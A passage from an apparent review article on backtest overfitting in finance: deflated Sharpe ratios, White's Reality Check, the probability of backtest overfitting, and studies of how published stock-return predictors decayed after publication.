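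The choice of method can also change whether a strategy passes. The strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 fails, with an adjusted p-value of 0.15. But Harvey and Liu also calculate that a strategy with 10% volatility needs to return 7.4% a year over 20 years, a Sharpe ratio of 0.74, to pass BHY after 300 tests, compared with 4.4% a year for a single test. The hurdle is this low because they draw the other test results from a model of published stock predictors, in which only 44% of the strategies tried have a true average return of zero. A researcher whose 300 trials are variants of one trading rule has no grounds for that assumption.

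### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The corrections above treat returns as normally distributed. The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado adjusts for non-normal returns as well as for the number of trials. With all Sharpe ratios expressed per period (per day, for daily returns), it is

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) ).

Here SR is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio, *T* is the number of returns, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability using the bell curve. The threshold SR₀ is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of *N* trials by luck alone. It equals √*V* times the expected maximum from the previous section, where *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials.

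The remaining two inputs describe the shape of the winner's returns. Skewness, γ₃, is negative when the largest deviations from the average tend to be losses. Kurtosis, γ₄, measures how common extreme returns are, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make the measured ratio less certain, which increases the denominator. If a strategy has occasional large losses and the sample contains few of them, the measured average return will be too high and the standard deviation too low, and both errors raise the Sharpe ratio.

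*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) shows how much non-normal returns can matter, using a fund with 24 monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If the returns were normal, the formula would give 98.2% confidence that the true ratio exceeds zero. With the fund's actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2, it gives 91.3%. The formula can also be solved for the length of record an investor needs. If the measured ratio is 2, showing with 95% confidence that the true ratio exceeds 1 takes 3.2 years of monthly returns if they are normal, but 5.0 years if their skewness is −0.72 and their kurtosis is 5.78. Both lengths assume a single trial.

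*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post that implements the full formula, gives an example with 100 trials. The winner has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, skewness of −3 and kurtosis of 10, and the variance of the annual ratios across trials is 0.5. With 252 trading days in a year, the steps are:

1. The winner's daily ratio is 2.5/√252 = 0.1575.
2. The daily threshold is √(0.5/252) × 2.53 = 0.1127, or 1.79 a year.
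3. The numerator is (0.1575 − 0.1127) × √1,249 = 1.58.
4. The denominator is √(1 + 3 × 0.1575 + 9/4 × 0.1575²) = √1.528 = 1.236.
5. The result is Φ(1.58/1.236) = Φ(1.28) = 0.90.

The strategy therefore fails a 95% test, even though most investors would find its Sharpe ratio excellent. Most of the deflation comes from selection. With a threshold of zero, the result would be above 99.99%, while with normally distributed returns and 100 trials it would be 94%. With about 45 trials instead of 100, the strategy would just pass.

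The 0.90 is one minus a p-value, so it means that a score at least this high would occur 10% of the time if the true ratio were equal to the threshold. The blog post misinterprets it as a 10% chance that the strategy earns nothing.

The 95% test is also much stricter than it sounds. Its threshold is the average best score of worthless strategies plus a full margin of error for a single strategy. For 100 trials, the winner must score 2.53 + 1.64 = 4.17 standard errors above zero, whereas a one-sided Bonferroni test at 5% requires 3.29. If all 100 strategies were worthless and their ratios differed only by noise, the winner would pass in about one search in 670, rather than the one in 20 that a 95% test suggests.

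Another problem is that *V* mixes noise with real differences in merit. In the previous section's example of 100 strategies that differed in merit, the best scored 1.79 on average and had a true ratio of 0.89. But *V* was 0.5, half of it from real differences in merit, so the threshold was also 1.79. The typical winner would therefore receive a deflated Sharpe ratio of only about 50%.

### Estimating the winner's true ratio

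An investor who wants to know how much to put into a strategy needs an estimate of its true ratio more than a pass or a fail. Pav compared several estimators on simulated searches and found that the James-Stein estimator did best across many realistic settings. It pulls the winner's score towards the average of all *k* trials:

estimate = average + *s* × (best − average),

where *s* = 1 − (*k* − 2) × (noise variance) / (sum of squared deviations from the average), or zero if that is negative.

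If the scores vary no more than noise alone would cause, *s* is close to zero and the estimate is close to the average of all trials. If they vary much more, most of the variation must be real, and the winner's estimate stays close to its original score.

In the blog post's example of 100 trials, five years of data imply a noise variance of about 1/5 = 0.2, while the observed variance is 0.5. So *s* = 1 − (98 × 0.2)/(99 × 0.5) = 0.60, and if the trials averaged zero, the winner's estimated Sharpe ratio is about 1.5. A strategy can therefore fail the deflated Sharpe ratio test and still have an estimated ratio that an investor would be very pleased with.

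This estimate can also be wrong. It works best when true merit follows a bell curve. In Pav's simulations, it was too high when merit was spread evenly or took only two values, and the true ratios varied widely. Pav cautions that the simulations covered only a handful of configurations. Still, for deciding how much to invest, shrinking the score this way seems more useful than a test that nearly every strategy fails.

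### White's Reality Check

A researcher who has kept the returns of every strategy can account for their correlations directly. White's Reality Check (2000) does this by resampling the historical record. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, describe the calculation, which in its simplest form has four steps:

1. Compute each strategy's average return relative to a benchmark, such as cash, and note the highest.
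2. Draw days at random from the record, with replacement, and recompute the averages. The same days apply to every strategy.
3. Subtract each strategy's original average from its new one, so that what remains is only luck, and note the highest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which luck alone beats the original best.

Every strategy uses the same resampled days, so the results of near-identical strategies rise and fall together, and a thousand of them affect the correction little more than one would. Researchers therefore don't have to estimate how many of the trials were independent. They usually draw blocks of consecutive days to preserve short-term patterns in the returns.

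Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) addresses a weakness in the Reality Check. Step 3 treats every strategy as if its true average return equalled the benchmark's, even strategies that clearly lose money. A volatile loser can then have some of the highest scores produced by luck, so adding bad strategies to the list makes it harder for a good one to pass. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains that Hansen re-centres the distribution that represents luck, which makes the test better at detecting real merit. Strategies that did very badly then have little influence on that distribution. Romano and Wolf (2005) extended the Reality Check by removing the strategies that pass and repeating the test on the rest. This identifies all the strategies that beat the benchmark, while the Reality Check considers only the best.

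Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) applied the Reality Check to nearly 8,000 technical trading rules, which use only past prices and similar market data, on a century of daily values of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Harvey and Liu cite their work as evidence that some well-established anomalies disappear after a correction for data mining. But up to 1986, the best trading rule beat the benchmark even after the correction. This success did not continue over the next ten years. The correction made luck an unlikely explanation for the earlier profits, but it did not guarantee that they would continue.

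In *Anomalies and Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Chordia, Goyal and Saretto (2018) compared correction methods on more than two million strategies built from standard databases of US share prices and company accounts. They recommend only adaptive methods for finance, such as one derived from Romano and Wolf's procedure.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The methods so far judge a strategy. Bailey and colleagues, in their paper on the probability of backtest overfitting, judge the act of selection. They define this probability as the chance that the strategy with the best in-sample score will rank below the median of all the strategies tried when scored out-of-sample. To estimate it, they use a form of cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves sometimes for selection and sometimes for testing:

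1. Put the returns of all *N* strategies in a table, with one row per period and one column per strategy.
2. Cut the table into an even number of equal blocks of consecutive rows, such as A, B, C and D.
3. List every way to choose half of the blocks. Four blocks give six choices: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD.
4. For each choice, find the strategy with the best score on the chosen blocks. Then find its rank among all *N* strategies on the remaining blocks.
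5. Count how often that rank is below the median. This share is the estimated probability of backtest overfitting.

The paper recommends 16 blocks, which give 12,870 choices (misprinted in the paper as 12,780). The procedure requires no assumptions about the distribution of returns and works with any performance measure.

Bailey and colleagues tried the procedure on their calendar search over random prices and estimated a 55% probability of overfitting. They then generated new prices with a real effect by raising returns on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The winning rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 from the random prices, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The procedure thus distinguished between two backtests that would have looked similar to an investor.

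A value near 50% means selection does no better than chance. In one of the paper's test cases, the value is nearly 100% for 100 worthless strategies, but this is because each was adjusted to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period, which forces the reversal described in the previous section. The paper's suggestion to reject anything above 5% seems too strict, since it would have rejected the calendar rule that exploited a real effect.

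The measure only compares strategies with each other, so it can mislead in both directions. If all the strategies are about equally profitable, the selected strategy's out-of-sample rank is close to random, and the probability is high even though any of them would make money. If all of them lose money but one reliably loses less, the probability is low. The paper therefore also reports how often the selected strategy loses money out-of-sample.

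Koshiyama and Firoozye object that the procedure doesn't keep time in order and that its test sets overlap heavily. It may select a strategy on blocks A and D and test it on B and C, which no trader could have done. The overlap undermines the paper's claim that 12,870 choices make the estimate accurate to within about one percentage point, because that calculation treats the choices as independent when they all reuse the same 16 blocks.

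Finally, the procedure is poorly suited to searches in which an optimizer uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final result of each such search, but a researcher who ran one long search would then have a single column and nothing to compare it with. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the probability of overfitting to choose strategies, since a search can overfit to that measure too.

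### How many trials were there?

All these corrections depend on a record of what the researcher tried, and researchers seldom keep or publish one. If someone tries 1,000 strategies and reports 20, a reader applying Bonferroni's method would multiply the p-values by 20 instead of 1,000, and the Reality Check would resample the returns of only the 20 reported strategies. *Machine Learning*, a paper from the investment firm AQR, calls disclosure of the discarded results the key to the problem and demonstrates how to report them for a real strategy.

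Even a conscientious researcher may not know which trials to count. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who look at the same data should be penalized for one another's tests. Someone who tests a momentum strategy today is testing an idea that became popular because it worked in the same price data. Harvey and Liu count at least 316 published factors for explaining share returns and suggest that researchers may have tried thousands more.

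Statistics also cannot recover the missing trials from the published successes. López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) prove in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* that in-sample results produced by search and selection are not enough on their own to determine the share of false discoveries. Their proof is relevant to a dispute over how many published stock predictors are false, which the next section covers.

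*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) is a rare case of a project that logged its trials, with 545 recorded by its main evaluation. The test period lasted only 139 days, so the threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, far above the ratio of any strategy tested. Most of the logged trials were not trading strategies and had no Sharpe ratio, so the variance *V* had to come from a theoretical formula. The log allowed an honest correction, but a strategy was very unlikely to pass it on so short a record.

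When trials are correlated, their total number overstates how much searching took place. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an effective number of independent trials in the deflated Sharpe ratio instead of the number of parameter settings. A common way to estimate this effective number is to group strategies whose returns move together and count the groups.

The estimated number of independent trials, *N*, can determine whether a strategy passes. The calendar search had 8,800 versions, but its best score on random prices was about what 100 independent trials would give. Suppose a similar search on four years of real prices found a rule with a Sharpe ratio of 2.3. Its deflated Sharpe ratio is 98% with *N* = 100 and 78% with *N* = 8,800 (assuming normal returns, and that the trials differ only by noise). There is no uniquely correct way to group strategies, so a researcher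 can look for a grouping that lets the rule pass. It would be better to report the result for a range of *N*, including the full count.

### Missed discoveries and dependent returns

Stricter tests miss more good strategies. A test's power, the probability that it accepts a strategy that really works, is low for typical strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, backtested over 20 years, will have a t-statistic of 2.24 on average, so an ordinary two-sided test at 5% accepts it about 61% of the time. If it is one of 200 trials, Bonferroni's method accepts it about 8% of the time, and a 95% threshold on the deflated Sharpe ratio accepts it about 1.5% of the time. Failing such a test is therefore very weak evidence that a strategy is worthless.

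*False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) proposes a method that estimates the rates of both false and missed discoveries by repeated resampling. A researcher can then set the t-statistic hurdle according to the ratio of missed to false discoveries they find acceptable. This seems the right approach in principle, because the two errors have different costs. A fund that can first test a strategy with a small amount of money should tolerate more false discoveries than one that must commit the full amount at the start.

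Recent work has focused on making margins of error more realistic. López de Prado and colleagues list five common mistakes in using the Sharpe ratio, including neglect of statistical power and minimum sample length. They also derive an approximate formula for the ratio's sampling distribution when returns are non-normal and correlated over time. The older formula, used in the denominator of the deflated Sharpe ratio, has no term for this serial correlation, although *The Sharp Razor* claimed otherwise. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* treats serial correlation as a separate correction.

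If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, and the dependence fades geometrically, the standard error of a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio is about 22% larger than the usual formula implies. A t-statistic of 2.0 is then equivalent to only about 1.6. In simulations, the new framework gave more reliable results than ordinary t-tests and standard multiple-testing corrections. According to a summary of López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd's *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, the framework also includes Bayesian methods for the false discovery rate, which account for how plausible a strategy was before the test.

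Volatility clustering is a different kind of dependence. Markets go through calm and turbulent spells, so the size of today's price change helps predict the size of tomorrow's, even if its direction doesn't. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive the margin of error for an estimated signal-to-noise ratio under GARCH(1,1). In this standard model of volatility clustering, today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and the square of yesterday's unexpected return. They also show that the usual rule, that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of returns, holds only if estimates of variance improve at that rate too. Long turbulent spells and extreme returns can prevent this. A few years of calm data may then be a much poorer guide to a strategy's risk than the number of days suggests.

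### Better procedures

Researchers can also work in ways that leave less to correct. The previous section described how Dwork and colleagues overfitted a holdout by consulting it repeatedly. They also proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout. The analyst can query the holdout only through a program, which computes each answer on both the training set and the holdout. If the two answers are close, the program returns only the training answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout answer plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst can no longer use the holdout.

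The reusable holdout can answer a very large number of questions, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment on pure noise, where the true accuracy was 50%, an ordinary holdout showed an accuracy of more than 63%, while the reusable holdout kept the reported accuracy near 50%. But the method depends on a large holdout of independent records, and that experiment had 10,000. A Sharpe ratio estimated from a five-year holdout of market returns already has a standard error of about 0.45, and adding enough noise to protect the holdout would hide most real strategies.

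Splitting the data reduces statistical power even if the researcher uses the holdout only once. Harvey and Liu imagine a researcher with 1,000 observations who uses half of them to choose among 100 strategies. Some good strategies will fail this first test through bad luck. With a 90–10 split, more of them will pass, but the 100 observations left for the second test are too few to tell good strategies from bad ones. Harvey and Liu tentatively suggest a lenient first stage that accepts p-values up to 0.2, followed by a test on the holdout. A strategy would also have to pass a multiple-testing correction on the full data.

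*A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2019) sets out a broader list of rules. Researchers should have an economic reason for a strategy before they test it, and should record every variant and combination they try. They should choose the sample period and the treatment of outliers in advance, include trading costs, prefer simple models, and resist adjusting a strategy after it has gone live. The protocol also covers incentives, because analysts rewarded only for successful backtests will produce them. It calls for firms to reward good research even when the strategy fails.

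None of these rules requires new mathematics, and recording trials provides the input that all the corrections lack. Requiring an economic reason for a strategy is less reliable. It helps if it limits what the researcher tests, but a reader cannot easily tell whether the reason came before the result.

### Errors outside the sample

A correction for the number of trials adjusts for luck in the historical sample. It cannot detect wrong trading costs or look-ahead bias, because it takes the backtest's returns as given. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* notes that a strategy can also pass every multiple-testing correction and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio when different software runs the same backtest.

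No correction accounts for a future that differs from the past. The resampling methods use only past data, and the formulas assume that future returns will come from the same distribution. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-validation accounts for a structural break, such as a lasting change in how a market works, only if it happened within the data.

The adjustments for skewness and kurtosis have the same limitation. In a sample without a crash, the crash-insurance fund from the first section may have a measured skewness close to zero, so the deflated Sharpe ratio would make almost no adjustment for the fund's main risk.

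## What studies of published stock predictors found

The corrections in the previous section estimate how far a strategy's returns will fall short of its backtest. Published stock predictors allow the shortfall to be measured directly. Since the 1970s, researchers have published hundreds of these predictors, which are measurable features of a company or its shares that supposedly forecast returns. Many papers call them anomalies or factors. Each paper used data ending on a known date, so its predictor can be tested on years of later prices that the researchers could not have seen.

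### How the studies work

Researchers collect predictors from journals and rebuild each one from standard databases of US share prices and company accounts. To turn a predictor into a trading strategy, they regularly rank companies by it, for example by the ratio of book value to market value. A simulated trader buys the fifth (or tenth) of companies that should do best according to the original paper, and sells short the same fraction that should do worst. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The strategy earns the difference between the two groups' returns, so movements of the whole market largely cancel out.

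The researchers then compare the strategy's average return in the original sample, in the gap between the end of that sample and publication, and after publication. The gap is useful because the original authors could not fit their predictor to it, and most investors had not yet read the paper. Returns below are before trading costs unless stated otherwise.

### Returns before and after publication

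McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, applied this design to 97 predictors from 80 papers. They included only peer-reviewed papers that reported a result significant at the 5% level and used publicly available data. On average, the original sample covered 27 years, the paper came out almost five years after the sample ended, and 13 years of returns followed publication.

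| Period | Average return per month | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The figures in the last column come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns. The averages alone would give declines of 31% and 55%.

Three explanations of the original returns imply different patterns in later returns. If every predictor were a chance result in the sample studied, returns should drop to zero once the sample ended. If the returns were fair compensation for risk, publication should change nothing, because investors who understood the risk would still demand that compensation. If the market had mispriced the shares and readers of the paper corrected the prices, returns should fall after publication but not before.

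McLean and Pontiff attribute the decline in returns partly to statistical bias, their term for overfitting and similar research errors, and partly to investors trading on published research. They treat the 26% decline before publication as an upper bound on the bias because some traders read working papers, and their trades would already have reduced returns. Subtracting 26% from the 58% decline after publication implies that trading on published research removed at least 32% of the original return.

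These bounds are imprecise. The decline before publication is 0.150 percentage points a month with a standard error of 0.077, so its 95% confidence interval is about zero to 52% of the original return. The interval for the decline after publication is 28% to 88% of the original return. The difference between the two declines is statistically significant (p = 0.024), but its size is uncertain.

McLean and Pontiff tested whether returns had fallen for all predictors as trading became cheaper. They compared published and unpublished predictors within the same month, which removes any change that affects all predictors equally. Returns were still 53% lower after publication.

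The timing of the decline is harder to interpret. In the first year after the original samples ended, returns were about as high as before. Monthly returns were then more than 0.2 percentage points lower, and more than 0.4 points lower in the third and fourth years after publication. Overfitting alone should cause an immediate drop, but McLean and Pontiff warn that splitting the data this finely leaves little statistical power.

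### Signs that investors traded on the papers

McLean and Pontiff also looked for direct evidence that investors traded on the published predictors. After publication, trading volume in the stocks that a predictor selects rose by 18.7%. Short selling also shifted in the direction that the papers recommended. Within the original samples, the proportion of a company's stock sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher among the stocks to sell than among the stocks to buy. After publication, this gap widened by another 0.32 points.

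After publication, a predictor's returns also began to move with those of other published predictors. Before publication, its returns had moved with those of other unpublished predictors, with a regression coefficient of 0.75. After publication, that coefficient fell to about 0.1, and the coefficient on published predictors rose from zero to about 0.64. Crowding would produce this pattern, since funds that trade on published research would buy and sell the portfolios based on published predictors at the same time.

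Returns after publication were higher for predictors that select small, illiquid or volatile shares. This fits the same explanation, because those shares are costly or risky to trade. McLean and Pontiff also cite the larger declines among predictors with higher original returns, and suggest that traders pursue the most profitable ones. That evidence is weaker, because overfitting would also produce larger declines among those predictors.

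### How many published predictors are false?

In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016), Harvey, Liu and Zhu examined how strong the original evidence should have been, given how many predictors researchers had tried, without waiting for new data. They catalogued 316 predictors from 313 papers, 63 of which were still working papers. After correcting for multiple testing, they concluded that a new predictor needs a t-statistic above 3.0 rather than the usual 2.0, and that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false."

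Harvey and colleagues consider even a t-statistic hurdle of 3.0 lenient, because nobody can count the failed predictors that were never published. In a hypothetical example, researchers test 700 factors and publish 100. Half of the published factors are worthless, and another 100 genuine factors remain unpublished. Harvey and colleagues would set a lower hurdle for predictors derived from economic theory, because they argue that theory leaves less room for data mining.

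They also object that McLean and Pontiff may have understated the decline. Twelve of the 97 predictors had t-statistics below 1.5 when McLean and Pontiff rebuilt them, even in the original sample period. McLean and Pontiff included these 12 in their main estimate, but measured the decline from the rebuilt returns, not the higher returns in the original papers.

Still, returns after the original samples limit how many predictors can be false. A worthless predictor's average return falls to zero once the sample ends, and there is no reason to expect a genuine one's to rise. If worthless predictors had accounted for most of the original returns, the average would have fallen by more than half between the end of the sample and publication. McLean and Pontiff estimate that it fell by 26%, and the top of their margin of error is 52%, barely more than half. So the claim that most predictors are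 false looks too pessimistic for these 97, unless the false ones had unusually small original returns.

Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, are more optimistic still, estimating that correcting for publication bias lowers the returns of 156 predictor portfolios by only 12%. They argue that returns differ between predictors by far more than noise could explain, so most of the differences must be real. They calculate that a t-statistic of 1.8 is high enough for predictors that can survive journal review.

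The hurdles of 1.8 and 3.0 for largely the same literature can differ so much because each depends on assumptions about unpublished trials. López de Prado and Fabozzi's proof, mentioned in the previous section, implies that in-sample results cannot show which assumptions are right. Data from outside the samples are more informative.

Data from before a study's sample period can also be used to test its predictor. In *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, Linnainmaa and Roberts (2017) tested accounting-based predictors on years before and after the original samples. Most had lower returns and Sharpe ratios in both periods than in the original samples. Investors in the earlier years could not have traded on research that had not yet been published, so competition after publication cannot explain the weaker early results. Linnainmaa and Roberts conclude that the majority of these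 predictors are probably artifacts of data snooping, another name for overfitting. Theirs is the strongest evidence in this literature for that view, although a genuine predictor could also have failed in a very different early market.

### Why replication rates range from 35% to 83%

Researchers also dispute whether the original results hold up when others recompute them. In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) rebuilt 452 predictors with a uniform method, and 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. The failure rate was 96% for predictors related to trading frictions, such as how easily investors can trade a share. Raising the hurdle to 2.78 to account for multiple testing increased the overall failure rate to 82%.

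Much of this comes from how they treated microcaps, companies whose market value would place them in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange. According to *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)*, a blog post on the dispute, microcaps make up 60.7% of US stocks but only 3.2% of total market value. Many original papers gave every company equal weight, which gives microcaps far more influence on the results than weighting by value, as Hou and colleagues did. Hou and colleagues also set the boundaries between groups using only New York Stock Exchange companies, so that microcaps would not dominate the extreme groups.

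Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, replied that most predictors do replicate. Kelly and Pedersen have positions at AQR, an investment firm that may use similar strategies. In a 2021 draft, Jensen and colleagues show how the replication rate changes with each choice:

| Step | Predictors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35.0% |
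| Use a longer sample, 15 more predictors and different portfolios | 56.2% |
| Drop predictors for which the original paper reported no significant return | 63.9% |
| Remove returns due to exposure to the market | 83.2% |
| Apply a standard multiple-testing correction | 78.2% |
| Use a Bayesian model instead of that correction | 83.2% |
| Add data from other countries, 93 in all | 83.2% |

(Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable* gives the final rate as 82%.)

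In the first step, Jensen and colleagues compared the top and bottom thirds of companies instead of tenths. They still weighted companies by value, but capped the weights so that a few very large ones would not dominate. They held each portfolio for one month, whereas Hou and colleagues had also tested six and twelve months.

Removing market exposure raises the rate by another 19 points. Suppose a trader buys shares that move little with the market and sells short shares that move a lot. This portfolio loses money when the market rises, which it usually does, so its average return may be about zero even if the shares it buys are good value. Its alpha, the return left after subtracting the part due to market exposure, can still be clearly positive. Alpha seems the better measure for an investor deciding whether to add the strategy to other holdings, since market exposure is cheap to hedge.

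Jensen and colleagues use a Bayesian model that assumes true alphas follow a bell curve around zero, so it shrinks every estimate towards zero. The model also uses results for related predictors to judge each one. If one ratio of price to fundamentals has done moderately well, good results for similar ratios, or for the same ratio in other countries, make its result more credible. In a standard correction, by contrast, additional predictors mainly make the test stricter. In the US data, the shrinkage and the support from related predictors almost exactly cancel out.

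This model's estimated false discovery rate is only 0.1%, but that rate depends on a narrow definition of "false". If true alphas follow a bell curve, practically none is exactly zero, so the model can count a predictor as false only if its alpha is negative. A predictor whose alpha is positive but too small to cover trading costs counts as true. The US tests also include the years of data in which the predictors were originally found. Jensen and colleagues address this by choosing the prior from out-of-sample data, and the replication rate stays between 80.7% and 83.2%.

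In "Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?", Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen see some decay in a strategy's alpha after the backtest as normal, because anyone who starts out sceptical should expect future alpha to lie somewhere between zero and the backtested value. Out-of-sample returns fell somewhat more than their model predicts, which they attribute to competition, data mining or both.

The two groups largely asked different questions. Hou and colleagues tested whether a predictor earned a clearly positive raw return in a portfolio dominated by large companies, while Jensen and colleagues tested whether it predicted returns beyond what exposure to the market explains. Many predictors pass only the second test, which is more lenient.

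### Large companies after 2005

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, asked what a fund that avoids very small companies could have earned. They split the data for about 200 published predictors by date and by company size. The group of larger companies contains the biggest ones that together make up 90% of market value. The table gives the median predictor's monthly return.

| | All companies | Larger companies only |
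|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The 0.07% is before trading costs. Chen and Welch cite earlier work that implies costs of about 0.2% a month for a typical predictor. Profitability measures did best among larger companies, with a median return of 0.24%.

To allow for luck, Chen and Welch use a method close to the James-Stein estimator from the previous section, but shrink returns towards zero instead of the average. Luck alone would give the t-statistics a variance of about 1, and the actual variance after 2005 was 1.09. They therefore multiply each return by 1 − 1/1.09, or about 0.08, which cuts the best return from 0.66% to 0.06% a month. Shrinking towards the average would leave 0.13%. With 170 predictors, the variance estimate has a standard error of at least 0.12, so the multiplier could plausibly be as high as 0.25. None of these adjustments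 would leave much after costs.

Chen and Welch conclude that the predictors were real but that investors have largely eliminated their returns by trading on them. The table alone cannot establish this. The years through 2005 overlap heavily with the original samples, so overfitting would also make the top row look better than the bottom one. For a fund manager who wants to use published predictors on larger companies, though, the cause matters less than the result, which is close to zero.

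### Searching without a theory

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published predictors with the output of a search that deliberately used no economic reasoning. They divided each of 242 variables, nearly all of them items from company accounts, by each of 65 others. They did the same with the yearly change in each variable. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios, most of which economists would have had no reason to test.

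For each published predictor, *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* selected the ratios with a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 over the same years as the original paper. On average, about 6,000 ratios passed per predictor. The study then rescaled every strategy to a return of 1% a month in the original sample and tracked its returns afterwards.

Published predictors kept 53% of their original return, and mechanically found ones kept 51%. A small difference remained when Chen and colleagues compared each published predictor only with mechanically found ratios that had a similar t-statistic and return. The mechanical search also found many of the published ideas. It identified company investment, share issuance and accruals (the gap between reported profit and cash received) using only data from 1963 to 1980, which in some cases ended decades before anyone published a paper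 about them.

Such a crude search worked because company accounts evidently contain a lot of information about future returns. If all 29,315 ratios were worthless, about 1,300 would still pass the threshold of 2 by luck. About 6,000 passed, so luck can explain less than a quarter of them. For comparison, Chen and colleagues formed 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols. Those that passed the same threshold earned about zero afterwards.

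The larger search produced the better results, which is consistent with the earlier finding that more trials mean more overfitting because the effect of extra trials depends on how candidates are selected. Chen and colleagues say the amount of data mining is irrelevant, and this is true in their model because they keep everything above a fixed threshold. The average quality of what passes then depends on the candidates' merit rather than their number. If someone keeps only the single best of 29,315 ratios, the luck in the winning score grows with the number of trials.

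Individual predictors also varied widely around the average. From 1964 to 1989, a strategy based on the ratio of retained earnings to market value returned 1.38% a month, almost exactly the same as momentum, the well-known strategy of buying shares that have recently risen and selling those that have fallen. From 1990 to 2021, momentum earned 0.66% a month, while the ratio strategy lost 0.19% a month.

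### Theory gave no protection

Many researchers trust a backtest more if an economic theory explains it. The most respected explanation is risk. If certain shares do badly in bad times, investors will hold them only for a higher average return, and that should remain true after the pattern is widely known.

Chen and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 199 predictors, which attributed 36 of them to risk and 117 to mispricing, and took no clear position on the other 46. After the original sample, returns fell by about 42% for predictors without a risk explanation and by 71% for those with one. The difference between the groups is only marginally significant, but the decline in the risk group is clear.

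Mathematical models did not help either. Only 25 of the predictors had one, and those with more rigorous models did worse on average. One economist built a detailed model to explain why companies with large real estate holdings earn higher returns, and calibrated it to match the US economy. The original sample ended in 2005, and from then until 2022 the predictor earned 0.01% a month. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that rigour hurts.

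The mechanically generated strategies kept half their returns afterwards, which is evidence against the popular view that every backtest found by searching is overfit. Another popular view is that a good explanation makes a backtest safe, but the risk-based predictors lost the most. These data therefore give little support to Harvey and colleagues' lower hurdle for theory-based predictors.

Chen and colleagues compare their result with the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that large searches tend to beat hand-crafted solutions. They add that financial data are smaller and noisier than the data in chess or computer vision, and that competition can remove whatever a search finds, as their own figures show. Average returns for the strongest themes found in the 1963–1980 data did not decline from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they were only 40% of their original size.

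### Which predictors decay most

In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) used 72 predictors to try to find out which backtests will decay more than others, something investors would like to know in advance. Two of the three work at Capital Fund Management, an investment firm. Among the 60 predictors with an in-sample Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3, the ratio fell by 43% after publication.

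The year of publication was the best warning sign of decay, explaining 30% of the variation. In the fitted trend, a predictor published in 1990 kept its full Sharpe ratio, and the share kept fell by 5 percentage points with each later year of publication, so a predictor published in 2000 kept half. Later researchers may have had to search harder for something new, or hedge funds may have become faster at copying published predictors. A simpler possible explanation is that the data end in 2014, so the record after publication for a predictor published in 2008 covers only years in which nearly all predictors did badly.

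Measures of overfitting explained 15% of the variation. Predictors that took more than two arithmetic operations to calculate kept about 43% of their Sharpe ratio, compared with 92% for simpler ones. Predictors whose in-sample results depended heavily on a few observations also did worse. Falck and colleagues measured this dependence by removing the most profitable 0.1% of positions each month and recalculating the Sharpe ratio.

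Harvey and colleagues recommend a t-statistic hurdle of 3. An in-sample t-statistic below that was only a weak warning sign: the estimated effect was in the expected direction but could easily have been due to chance.

Falck and colleagues call competition's contribution to the decay marginal. As they expected, predictors that select larger companies, which are easier to trade, decayed more. Measures of how easy the stocks are to trade explained 11% of the variation in decay on their own, not much less than the overfitting measures, but added only 2 percentage points once the model included the other variables.

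These results come from about 60 predictors and 13 separate regressions. With a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests, only publication year would clearly remain significant. Dependence on a few observations would narrowly miss the threshold, and complexity would fail. The warning signs therefore also need to be tested on new data.

### Overfitting or competition?

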